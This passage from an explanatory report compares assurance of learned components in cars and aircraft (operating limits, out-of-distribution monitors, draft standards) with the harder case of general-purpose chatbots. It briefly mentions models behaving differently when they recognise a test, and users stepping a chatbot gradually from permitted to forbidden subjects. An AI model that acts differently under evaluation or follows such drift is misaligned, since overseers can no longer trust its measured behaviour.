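More fundamentally, the scales measure what an AI model can do. They can help a company decide when to pass a task to a person, as Zhou and colleagues suggest, but they do not predict whether a model will misuse an ability it has. Zhou and colleagues say others could add scales for tendencies that affect safety, but those tendencies would be harder to measure because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

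### Operating limits for cars and aircraft

A manufacturer can also limit a learned component to conditions in which there is good evidence that it works. Car makers call these conditions the operational design domain, which may include the type of road, weather, time of day and speed. Under UN Regulation 157, for example, an automated lane-keeping system may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. When the car is about to leave those conditions, the system must prompt the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, it must slow the car to a stop.

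Some departures are easy to detect, because a map shows the type of road and a sensor can measure rain. But no sensor measures whether a scene contains something the network has never encountered. A monitor can compare the network's activations with those from its training data and raise an alarm when they differ too much. Suppose it catches 90% of unfamiliar scenes and gives a false alarm on 1% of familiar ones. If one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, then in a million scenes the monitor catches 90 unfamiliar ones, misses ten, and raises about 10,000 false alarms. A driver who had to take over at every alarm would soon stop using the system.

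Standards for learned components are recent. The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, in December 2024, as a specification rather than a full standard. In aviation, SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a standard together. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft, describes the approach. Engineers treat the trained network and the software that prepares its data as one component, and set requirements for the component's performance and data at the level of the whole system.

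The first edition would cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It would also exclude any function that needs an assurance level above C. The highest level, A, is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. Aviation guidance generally allows a system failure of level C severity less than once in 100,000 hours. By the 3/T rule, 300,000 failure-free hours would support that rate, and 100 units running day and night would accumulate those hours in about four months. The limit therefore restricts learned components mostly to functions for which a test could provide much of the evidence.

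The committee had about 1,800 comments to address after its first ballot and aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A companion report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. Large language models would not qualify under the first edition, because developers train them partly by reinforcement learning.

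### Why open-ended use resists such limits

The aircraft-part predictor from the verification competition, which Collins Aerospace proposed as a realistic example for future aircraft, is a well-bounded component. Its inputs are sensor readings, so engineers can state a range for each and detect when one leaves it. Some specifications require the part's predicted life to stay within an expected range whenever the inputs stay within theirs. Others require the prediction to move in the right direction as readings change, a regularity that a beam has by nature. The best tools settled all 62 problems and found counterexamples for 17, so the developers know which requirements the networks still fail.

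A chatbot's input has no such ranges. A program can measure a prompt's length or identify its language, but neither determines whether the answer could do harm. A bank could restrict its chatbot to questions about accounts, but it would need a classifier to recognise those questions, and the classifier would be another network with its own errors. A customer can also move from a permitted subject to a forbidden one in small steps that each appear to stay on topic.

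Limits on actions are easier to enforce than limits on subjects. Ordinary software can restrict an agent to reading certain files, just as it can cap the shop chatbot's refunds. But an agent restricted this way is no longer a general-purpose assistant. Customers pay for general-purpose models because they can use them for tasks the developer never listed, and for those tasks an assessor has no stated range to compare with the tests.
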